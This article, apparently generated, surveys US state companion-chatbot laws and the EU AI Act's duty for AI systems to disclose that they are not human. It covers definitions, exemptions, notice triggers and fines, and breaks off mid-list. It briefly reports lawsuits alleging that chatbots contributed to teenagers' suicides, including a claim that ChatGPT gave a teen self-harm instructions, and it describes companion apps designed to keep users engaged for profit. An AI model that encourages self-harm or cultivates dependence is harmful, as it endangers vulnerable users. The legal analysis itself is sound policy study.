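# Laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limiting companion behaviour

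## Companion chatbots and the laws written for them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. People talk to these systems as friends, romantic partners, confidants or characters in a story. Since 2025 twelve US states have passed laws about them, and the European Union now applies a more general rule to AI systems that deal directly with people. The state laws put duties on the operator, the person or company that makes a chatbot available to users. The most common duty is to give an identity notice, a statement that the user is dealing with an AI, not a human. The state laws also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, and most restrict how a chatbot may behave towards a minor.

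The laws of 2025 mainly set out what operators had to disclose and when they had to refer someone to a crisis line. Those signed in the autumn of 2026 regulate the product itself, including how long a child may chat, what the chatbot may remember, and whether it may say that it has feelings.

### How a companion chatbot works

Companion chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Operators steer the model with written instructions that it receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. In a companion product, the instructions describe a persona, including its name, age, temperament, past and relationship to the user. The model then produces the replies that such a character would plausibly give. With other instructions, the same model would help with a tax return, which is partly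 why legislatures have found it hard to say which products their laws cover.

A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions. The app supplies the memory by saving earlier messages, or short notes drawn from them, and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. This lets a character ask on Thursday about the user's exam on Tuesday. California's Senate Bill (SB) 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), calls this "persistent conversational memory" and requires operators to turn it off by default for children.

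*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) records scripted walk-throughs of five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Replika opens with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. It then shows an animated character in a room that the user can furnish, with a "diary" that gives the impression the character has been busy while the app was closed. Paradot gives each character a job, a city, a voice and a photo gallery. Linky users receive unprompted messages from strangers who may be AI characters or people.

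Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising. On HiWaifu, a full-screen video advertisement plays each time the user opens a chat, and closing the chat brings up a prompt to talk to similar characters. Linky sets daily tasks and has slot-machine games. Subscribers who lose interest eventually cancel, and advertisements need viewers, so operators have a commercial reason to keep people talking. Not every warm reply is a sales technique, but this incentive explains why legislators distrust features that they might tolerate in a product whose operator didn't profit from users' attention.

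Some products that people use for company are sold for other purposes. Rauh and colleagues report that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT, a general assistant, each week in 2025, for purposes that included emotional support.

### How many people use them

The figure that legislators and advocates quote most comes from a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a US group concerned with children and technology. Rauh and colleagues report that 72% of respondents had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. A third used companions for social purposes such as practising conversation, friendship, role-play or romance, and about as many had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person.

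The 72% figure counts teenagers who had tried a companion chatbot, so it is little evidence of attachment. The third who took serious matters to a chatbot are closer to the laws' concern. Common Sense Media, which published the survey, wanted legislation. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's 2026 bill with the group and the state attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. That doesn't make the survey's numbers wrong, but they also rely on teenagers' own reports.

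The number of active companion apps has also grown quickly. Rauh and colleagues cite counts of 16 in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. They also cite a globally representative survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. The question covered every kind of AI system, so the figure overstates the audience for companion apps and is probably a better guide to how common it is to seek emotional support from any AI.

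### The deaths that moved legislators

Three teenagers' deaths come up often in the debate over these laws. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Both had been using Character.AI, a service on which people chat with characters that other users have created. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT.

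The deaths and the use of the chatbots are established, but the claim that the chatbots helped cause the deaths is an allegation the three families have made in lawsuits. Rauh and colleagues write that a Character.AI bot "allegedly" played a key role in the 14-year-old's death, but they state as fact, based on press reports, that ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old detailed instructions for ending his life. Chat logs can be used to establish what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to determine whether a teenager would have lived without the chatbot, and the logs alone are not enough to do so.

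Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots can also help. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) mentions a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. This too relies on people's own judgment of cause and effect, so it deserves the same caution. The bereaved parents had more influence on the law. They testified before state legislatures and the US Senate, and both Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened inquiries.

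### The sequence of laws

SB 1001, an early bot law that California passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to deceive a person online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A companion chatbot that discloses that it is software can cultivate a user's affection without violating this law.

New York enacted the first companion law in May 2025, as Part U of budget bill S3008C. It took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, 2025, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The law requires a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot is not human, shown when a conversation begins and repeated at intervals during use. It is partly meant to limit users' attachment, as well as to prevent mistaken identity. Alex Bores, a member of the state Assembly, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people who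 know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that the repeated notice is supposed to interrupt this.

California followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which was the first of these laws to add duties towards minors. Two stricter proposals failed that autumn, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Legislators removed an independent audit from SB 243 before passing it, and Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Newsom feared that AB 1064 could amount to a total ban.

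Both ideas came back within a year. Ten more states passed companion laws in 2026, beginning with Washington and Oregon in March. Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, a test close to the one Newsom had rejected. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, brought back the audit. The act is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

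SB 1119 requires operators that allow child users to assess risks before release and undergo independent audits, though operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of output, including romantic interest in the child, claims to feel emotion, and flattery out of proportion to the context.

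New York's second law, S9051B, came on 28 October. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines twelve "unsafe" features, including outputs that imply a personal relationship with the user and the use of health or personal information from an earlier session. An operator may offer these features only to users it has determined, by an approved age-checking method, not to be minors. The restriction therefore also covers adults who have not gone through such a check, which makes it wider than the ban for children described in news reports.

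Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that states are moving beyond disclosure and crisis response to regulating the design and operation of chatbots. Gluck also thought several of New York's categories were broad or undefined. Europe has so far stayed with disclosure, at least in its AI Act. Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, has no specific provisions on companions, break reminders or suicide.

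The companion laws of all twelve states require an identity notice and a crisis protocol, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The last column below therefore focuses on how each law words those duties or what it adds to them. For the ten states that joined in 2026, the reminder intervals come from *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) and most of the other details from Tobey and colleagues. The start date for Oregon and Washington comes from *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (Mayer Brown, 2026).

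| Jurisdiction | Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1001 (2018) | 1 July 2019 | No deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity to make a sale or influence a vote |
| New York | S3008C, Part U (2025) | 5 November 2025 | Notice at the start and at least every three hours, for all users; crisis protocol |
| California | SB 243 (2025) | 1 January 2026; yearly reports from 1 July 2027 | Notice where a reasonable person would be misled; published crisis protocol; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content |
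| European Union | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 (2026) | In force by 1 September 2026 | Hourly reminders for minors; evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation |
| Oregon | SB 1546 (2026) | 1 January 2027 | Break reminders for minors every three hours; further intervention if suicidal talk continues after a referral |
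| Washington | HB 2225 (2026) | 1 January 2027 | Reminders every three hours, hourly for minors; no claims to be human, to any user |
| New York | S9051B (2026) | 1 January 2027 | Twelve features off limits unless an age check shows that the user is not a minor |
| Colorado | HB 1263 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders every three hours; commercially reasonable age estimation; no posing as a licensed professional |
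| Connecticut | SB 5 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders every three hours, hourly for minors; no companions for minors if harmful interactions are foreseeable |
| Georgia | SB 540 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders every three hours, hourly for minors; age estimation in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Idaho | SB 1297 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders for minors every three hours; safeguards for minors |
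| Iowa | SF 2417 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders for all users every three hours; safeguards for minors |
| Nebraska | LB 525 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders for minors every three hours; safeguards for minors |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 (2026) | 2027 | Reminders for all users every three hours; no added duties for minors |
| California | SB 1119 (2026) | Main duties 1 July 2027 | Age determination, risk assessment, time limits, parental controls and limits on output for children; first audits due by 2029 |

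SB 1119, California's second companion chatbot law, deletes the part of the first, SB 243, that protects known minors. The text in GovBuddy gives no delayed date for that deletion. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, but SB 1119's new duties towards children start six months later. Read literally, this leaves known minors without SB 243's break reminders and limits on sexual content from January to June 2027, unless some other statute provides them. This may be a drafting oversight. SB 243's general crisis protocol and its notice for anyone who would otherwise be misled remain in place.

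### Why the counts of states differ

Counts of the states with such laws differ. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven in June 2026, when Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve on 1 September, after Hawaii's bill became law. Gluck and Fryc list sixteen enacted laws in fifteen states. Their tracker also includes general chatbot laws and mental-health chatbot laws, which adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, and it lists New York twice. SB 1119 and S9051B then added two laws to the total but no new states.

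Some of the disagreement is simply error. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted laws in 2026 but lists only eleven, and two of those, New York and California, passed theirs in 2025. It also reports that Georgia requires a reminder every three hours for all users, but omits the hourly reminder for minors that Gluck and Fryc record.

Some sources also give the wrong bill number. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 article calls Utah's law SB 452, while the organisation's tracker lists it as HB 452. A more consequential error appears in PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, which attributes New York's 2025 law to A6767, a separate Assembly bill with the same article heading, and tells operators to display a scripted warning in capitals of at least 16-point type. The enacted section, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications*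 (2025), requires a clear and conspicuous statement that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't specify a script or type size.

GovBuddy's page for SB 1119 reproduces the chaptered text, but the summary at the top includes two provisions that appeared only in earlier drafts: annual risk assessments and a yearly public report by the attorney general.

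## Which chatbots the laws cover

California's law covers chatbots based on what they can do, Oregon's based on what their makers designed them to do, and Colorado's based on whether they hold human-like conversations with the public. Apps such as Replika meet all three tests. ChatGPT and other general assistants probably meet California's and Colorado's but not Oregon's.

### Capability, design or conversation

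SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can address in ordinary language. The system must give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which it may do by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A system can meet this definition even if nobody intended it to provide company. SB 1119, California's second law, uses the same definition.

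SB 243 doesn't define "relationship" or "multiple interactions", and lawyers at the firm ZwillGen have interpreted the words in two ways. *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (ZwillGen, 2025) suggests that a system probably qualifies if users can prompt it to seem human and it can handle an exchange of several turns, which almost any chatbot can do. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, September 2026) adds that the system must be able to recall the user's past interactions, so the law wouldn't cover an assistant that starts afresh each session. The second interpretation seems better, because a relationship "across" interactions implies that something carries over from one to the next.

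Washington also defines companion chatbots by capability. To meet the definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), a system must give human-like responses and be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The wording is close to California's but does not mention social needs. A bookkeeping assistant that remembers its client could therefore meet Washington's definition, even though people would not use it for company, if "relationship" includes a working one.

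Oregon has the narrowest of these definitions. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained, human-like platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship", as Mayer Brown quotes it. The systems must do this by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had nearly the same list, according to a slide from WaTech (2025), Washington's state technology agency. Washington's bill also originally included unprompted emotional questions in its definition. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged legislators to change or remove that item, and the enacted law doesn't contain it.

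The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers any AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, image or sound. The definition does not mention a relationship with the user. Tobey and colleagues find similar language about simulating human conversation in the laws of Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Because Colorado's definition is so broad, the state relies on at least twelve exemptions to narrow the law.

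### What the laws leave out

All twelve states except Hawaii exempt business chatbots or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues. The statutes rarely explain the exemptions, but the wording usually makes the reasons fairly clear.

Customer service bots have a task to finish, and businesses gain little by prolonging the conversation. California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. Washington exempts the same kinds of bot unless the bot both sustains a relationship and produces outputs likely to stir the user's emotions. In 2026, California's legislature also passed a separate bill on customer service, AB 1609, which sets disclosure and operating requirements for large businesses' service chatbots, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

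Video game characters are exempt because their conversation is part of a game and should end when the game does. In California and Washington, the exemption applies only if the characters keep to topics related to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. This wording is awkward for games about serious subjects, since a soldier in a story about war trauma could lose the exemption by talking about that trauma.

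Both states exempt stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, which mostly take commands. The exemption doesn't cover assistants on phones, because they aren't stand-alone devices. A speaker loses the exemption if it either sustains a relationship or produces outputs likely to stir emotion, whereas Washington's service bots lose theirs only if they do both.

School, college and workplace tools serve a set purpose, usually under an institution's supervision. Washington exempts "narrowly tailored educational tools" that keep to the curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship. It also defines a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use", which excludes an employee drafting a report. SB 1119, in the text on GovBuddy, exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that provide one only to their own staff for work. Both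 exemptions apply only to SB 1119's duties towards children, and SB 243 has no equivalent exemptions.

California's SB 243 exempts game bots and voice assistants only if they can't engage with emotional or sensitive subjects. ZwillGen describes all the law's exemptions this way, which is slightly too strong, because the customer service exemption has no such condition. A general assistant that will discuss anything can't easily use any of these exemptions.

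### Six hard cases

The table applies four states' definitions to six products. The answers are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and a court could disagree, particularly with those marked "probably".

Some of the Colorado answers draw on the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August 2026. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version only shortly before the rules take effect on 1 January 2027, so the details may change.

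| Product | California | Washington | Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered: it can meet social needs | Probably covered: it can sustain a relationship | Probably not: its makers didn't design it as a companion | Probably covered, if it "primarily" simulates conversation |
| Homework tutor with a friendly persona | Probably covered if it remembers the pupil and will chat | Exempt in lessons if it keeps to the curriculum; otherwise probably covered | Probably exempt as educational software | Unclear: the persona may count as emotional companionship |
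| Talking toy that remembers the child | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered if designed as a friend that asks about feelings | Probably covered |
| Game character | Exempt if it can't leave the game or discuss mental health, self-harm or sex | Same as California | Exempt if limited to the game | Exempt if its dialogue stays on the game |
| Customer service bot that a lonely user chats with nightly | Probably exempt while it keeps to customer service | Covered if it sustains a relationship and stirs emotion | Probably exempt | Exempt while it keeps to narrow tasks |

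The tutor is hard to classify because its friendliness may be a teaching aid, a way of keeping the child in the app, or both. SB 243 has no exemption for school tools, and SB 1119's college exemption does not cover a company that sells a tutor to families.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* exempts features of other software unless their makers designed them to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. A tutor inside a larger learning app might therefore be exempt. The Colorado Department of Law's draft lists signs of such a design, including a name, an avatar, a fictional backstory, memory of past conversations and a failure to deal with sycophancy. No single sign is decisive, but a tutor that has an avatar and remembers past conversations with a pupil already shows two of them.

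A talking toy that remembers a child and acts as a friend does not qualify for the voice assistant exemption in California and Washington, even if it resembles a smart speaker. Colorado's definition expressly includes spoken communication, and the draft rules specify audio notices for products without a screen.

For game characters, Colorado's draft adds that the chatbot shouldn't be the main or only component of the game. Without this condition, a company could add a scoreboard to a companion app and call it a game. The draft does allow a self-contained part of a larger game to count as its own game.

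A customer can start using a customer service bot for companionship without the company changing the product. The Future of Privacy Forum asked in 2025 whether repeated customer service chats might count as a sustained relationship. California's phrase "used only for customer service" could refer to the company's purpose or to what customers do with the bot. The first reading makes more sense, because otherwise one customer seeking companionship could bring the whole bot under the law. But a company that lets its bot discuss a customer's divorce every evening can hardly say it uses the bot only for customer service.

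Washington's condition leads to a similar result more directly, because it depends on the bot's own conduct. Colorado exempts outputs on a "narrow and discrete topic", and the draft's examples are order updates, billing questions and appointments, none of which resembles comforting a lonely person. In all four states, the simplest protection for an operator is a bot that politely declines to talk about anything except the business.

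### Is a capability test too broad?

The best argument for a capability test is that people seek company from products sold for other purposes. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, and a law limited to products designed as companions would probably not have covered it. The survey findings on emotional support are further evidence of this, though they measure use rather than attachment.

Design tests are also easier to avoid. Oregon's definition lists three behaviours joined by "and", so an operator could remove the unprompted emotional questions, keep the memory and the intimate conversation, and argue that its product no longer qualifies.

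Critics object that a capability test covers nearly every chatbot. *A View from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a chatbot a company uses to build brand loyalty could easily count as a "companion" under Washington's law. The Reason Foundation's testimony on the Washington bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), asked for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members would have to comply, made a related complaint about Colorado's conversation test. It wants the rules to exclude general productivity tools, customer service functions and coding assistants, and it describes memory and personalisation as ordinary qualities that consumers expect.

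One reply is that the exemptions already narrow the laws' scope. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* treats Washington's exclusions as evidence that legislators wanted a narrow definition. The exclusions help a shop with a returns bot, and perhaps a school with a maths tutor, but not a general assistant, which has too many uses to fit any of them.

A broad definition arguably does little harm when the duties are light. Besides the identity notice and crisis protocol, SB 243 mainly requires a general assistant's operator to warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users should probably have a crisis protocol anyway.

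SB 1119 makes that reply less persuasive because it attaches much heavier duties to the same definition. If general assistants count as companion chatbots, then from July 2027 the default one-hour session limit will apply to a 16-year-old revising chemistry with one as well as to a 16-year-old chatting with a virtual girlfriend. A parent can change the limit, but only through a linked account. The capability test is reasonable for crisis referrals, which any chatbot might need to make, but less suitable for time limits, because their purpose depends on why the child is using the chatbot.

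### Who owes the duty

In many companion products, one company supplies the language model, another builds the app, and a user writes the character that other people talk to. EU law divides its duties between providers and deployers, while the state laws mostly place them on the operator.

SB 243 defines the operator as whoever "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". A platform is a service that lets people engage with companion chatbots, so the duties fall on the company that provides the app. A company that supplies the model for someone else's app isn't that app's operator, but it is the operator of any companion chatbot platform it offers directly. A person who writes a character isn't the operator either, because the company still provides the platform. The law also covers operators based in other states or countries if they make a platform available to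 users in California.

SB 1119 drops the word "platform" and defines an operator as a person who makes "a companion chatbot" available. Taken literally, this could include a hobbyist who publishes a character on someone else's app, who would then have to provide a risk assessment and parental controls. A court would probably resist that reading, since the hobbyist can't check users' ages or set time limits, but the earlier wording didn't raise the question.

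Washington's definition includes anyone who "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot for users in the state. That covers the app company and possibly a business that only resells access. In Colorado, an operator is anyone who develops a service and makes it publicly available, or who offers one to consumers. Under the draft rules, making a service publicly available includes supplying it to a third party "through sale, licensing, or other means". A company that licenses a finished chatbot to a toy maker could therefore be an operator alongside the toy maker. It is less clear whether a company that licenses only the underlying model would be an operator, because a model without an app may not be a conversational "service". NetChoice has asked Colorado to exclude business-to-business deployments that require a login.

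*California Companion Chatbot Bill*, a guide to SB 243 by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, stresses that a business deploying a chatbot can be the operator, and so responsible for complying with the law, even if another company built the chatbot. The guide suggests that such businesses may have to amend their vendor contracts, partly because California requires an annual count of crisis referrals and the vendor may be the only one with the logs.

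## When a chatbot must say it is an AI

Laws differ on when a chatbot must tell a person that it is an AI before or at the start of a conversation. California's 2018 bot law applies only to people who use a bot to deceive, while New York's companion law requires a notice for every user. An app sold openly as an AI girlfriend must therefore notify its adult users in New York, but probably not in California.

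### Deception in a sale or an election

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (2019), a person using a bot violates SB 1001, the 2018 law, only if they intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The deception must also aim at a purchase, a sale or a vote. Suppose a furniture shop's bot calls itself Sophie and describes a sofa accurately. The shop may well want customers to think Sophie is a person, but it probably doesn't break the law, because it isn't deceiving them about the sofa.

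The section bans the deception and protects anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot, but it doesn't strictly require anyone to give a notice.

The law's definition of a bot narrows it further, to an "automated online account" for which all or nearly all actions or posts "are not the result of a person" (Akin Gump, *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). The law also exempts companies that only provide the platform for someone else's bot. Assembly Bill 410 would have amended these provisions, but a committee held it back in August 2025 (California Legislature, *Bots*, 2025).

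### What a reasonable person would believe

Under SB 243, intent no longer matters for companion chatbots. An operator must give a notice if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing that they are talking to a human. An unusually trusting user's belief does not meet this test. Whether a reasonable person would be misled presumably depends on the chatbot's name, pictures and voice, and on how the operator advertises it.

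Levi, McTigue and Slawe point out in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test. They suggest giving the notice even if the operator thinks many people will realise that they aren't talking to a human, because users can sue. That seems sensible, since a one-line notice is easy to add. However, their summary slightly lowers the threshold by stating that the duty arises if the chatbot "could" mislead a reasonable person, whereas the enacted word is "would".

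Maine's standard is closer to whether a chatbot could mislead someone. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade and commerce in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer receives a notice. The rule covers speech as well as text, applies to "any other computer technology" as well as chatbots, and isn't limited to companions. A shop's service bot, which SB 243 exempts, needs a notice in Maine if customers could mistake it for an employee. A companion app that sells subscriptions is probably engaged in trade and commerce, but a hobbyist's free character might not be.

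California's two companion laws require the notice for minors regardless of the reasonable-person test. SB 243 requires operators to tell known minors that they are dealing with an AI. SB 1119, in the text on GovBuddy, requires a notice for all child users from 1 July 2027, in language and a format suited to a child. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give these protections, including the notice, to adults too.

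### When the user asks

Utah mostly requires disclosure only when the user asks. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the individual makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. "Are you a real person?" would presumably qualify, while "You sound tired today" wouldn't. The weakness of this rule is that someone who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

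The rule is stricter for people providing services in regulated occupations, who must prominently disclose their use of generative AI in "high-risk" interactions even if nobody asks. The National Law Review associates such interactions with sensitive personal information and significant personal decisions. A psychologist whose practice uses a chatbot to discuss patients' symptoms would probably need to give the notice. The chapter published by the Utah Legislature (2025) requires a spoken notice at the start of a spoken interaction and a written notice before a written one.

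Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) reports that an amendment moved the law's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027.

### A notice for everyone

New York's 2025 companion law requires an opening notice regardless of whether users are deceived or what they believe, so even people who know they are talking to software receive it. Washington's 2026 law takes the same approach.

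This is the easiest trigger to apply, because an operator doesn't have to guess what a reasonable person would think and a regulator can check for the notice by opening the app. Many people will be told something they already know, but New York's aim of limiting attachment doesn't depend on users mistaking the chatbot for a human.

### The European duty

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design their AI systems so that people who deal with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is the company or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The article applies to many more products than the companion laws do, including customer service bots, voice assistants and robots.

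The duty concerns how a system is designed, so a provider can't leave the notice to its business customers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the responsibility as lasting throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A shop that installs a ready-made chatbot under the maker's name doesn't have to give the notice under Article 50(1), but a company that modifies someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their systems in the EU, and open-source systems aren't exempt.

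Four conditions bring a product under the Article:

- It must be an AI system, which excludes an ordinary out-of-office reply.
- The provider must intend it to interact with people, so that they can give it input and it can respond. A spam filter doesn't do this.
- The interaction must be direct. If an employee uses AI to prepare an answer and then gives the answer personally, the customer isn't dealing directly with the AI.
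- There must be a natural person at the other end, not just another machine.

The European Commission lists AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems that meet all four conditions. AI systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, such as an AI undercover agent, are exempt, but a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still say it is an AI.

### What counts as obvious

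A provider need not give the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the Article as quoted by Pinsent Masons. This standard comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. Whether the use is obvious depends on the circumstances and context, so the same system may need a notice on a public website but not inside a software company.

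Under the guidelines, providers should first identify their audience, including people they didn't have in mind but who are reasonably likely to encounter the system. They should then consider how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is, and whether that person would recognise the AI. The European Commission would allow the exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". Knowing that chatbots exist isn't enough, because people may still fail to recognise one.

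The guidelines' examples give a fair idea of how narrow the exception is:

| Obvious: no notice needed | Not obvious: notice needed |
|---|---|
| A coding chatbot available only to professional developers | A chatbot on an online platform or helpdesk whose replies people may take for a human's |
| An internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI | A realistic avatar or voice in virtual reality |
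| A diagnostic tool intended only for trained health professionals | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
| AI in a home appliance that only helps to run the appliance | |
| A character in a single-player game, if every user can tell that no other person is playing | |

The owner of a robotic pet presumably knows that it is a machine. But the Commission is also thinking of other people who may come across it, including children and people with dementia, who may not know this.

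The guidelines nearly remove the exception for services open to the general public. Under them, a provider can't rely on it if the public includes vulnerable people to whom the use of AI is less obvious, and nearly every consumer app has some users like that. The Article's standard is a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and a court could decide that the Commission has replaced that person with the most easily confused member of the audience. But the Commission's concern does have a basis in the Act, since under its preamble providers are to take account of vulnerable groups. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, considers it unresolved how the test will work outside the listed examples.

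### Timing, accessibility and fines

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to be given no later than the person's first interaction with the system. The deadline applies to each person separately, so telling the first family member who uses a shared device doesn't cover the others.

The guidelines aren't entirely consistent about whether returning users need another notice. In one passage, a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction is enough in most cases, but another passage calls for at least one at the start of a session. The difference matters little for companion apps, because the Commission expects them to give periodic reminders anyway. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it.

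The notice must meet any accessibility rules that already apply to the product, such as the EU directives on public-sector websites and on consumer products and services. Article 50 doesn't add new accessibility rules, but under the guidelines, providers should adapt the notice to the people likely to receive it. For example, a notice that children may receive should use words they understand, and blind users need a notice that a screen reader can read aloud.

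The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with a general assistant that runs on its maker's own model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

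The notice duty has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Within Article 50, it delayed only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December. Some companies may have mistaken the Omnibus for a general delay.

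The status of the guidelines is less clear, because on 20 July the Commission approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that formal adoption would wait until all the language versions were ready and that the guidelines would apply only from then. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* was therefore premature in announcing in its headline that the Commission had adopted them.

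The Commission has probably adopted the guidelines since then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. However, it gives no adoption date, and Romanian is the only official EU language missing. Whether the guidelines have been adopted makes little difference, because they aren't binding even after adoption, the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Article means, and the duty itself doesn't depend on them.

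### What "clear and conspicuous" demands

SB 243 requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", but doesn't prescribe the notice's type size, position or exact wording. Under SB 1001, a disclosure must also be "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot communicates with. Under that wording, a correctly worded disclosure isn't enough if hardly anyone would notice it.

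The guidelines explain the EU's phrase "clear and distinguishable" in more detail than any of these statutes explains its own wording. Under them, a notice is clear if it is noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and distinguishable if it stands apart from the information around it. The guidelines have no force in the United States, but an American court would probably agree with them about the easy cases.

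A plain sentence at the start of the chat, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", meets the standard. A label that stays near the text box can reinforce it. On the phone the system should make a spoken statement at the beginning, because a tone alone isn't enough. The European Commission rejects several other methods when a provider uses them alone:

- a disclosure in the terms and conditions, which few people read
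- a label such as "assistant", which could also describe a person
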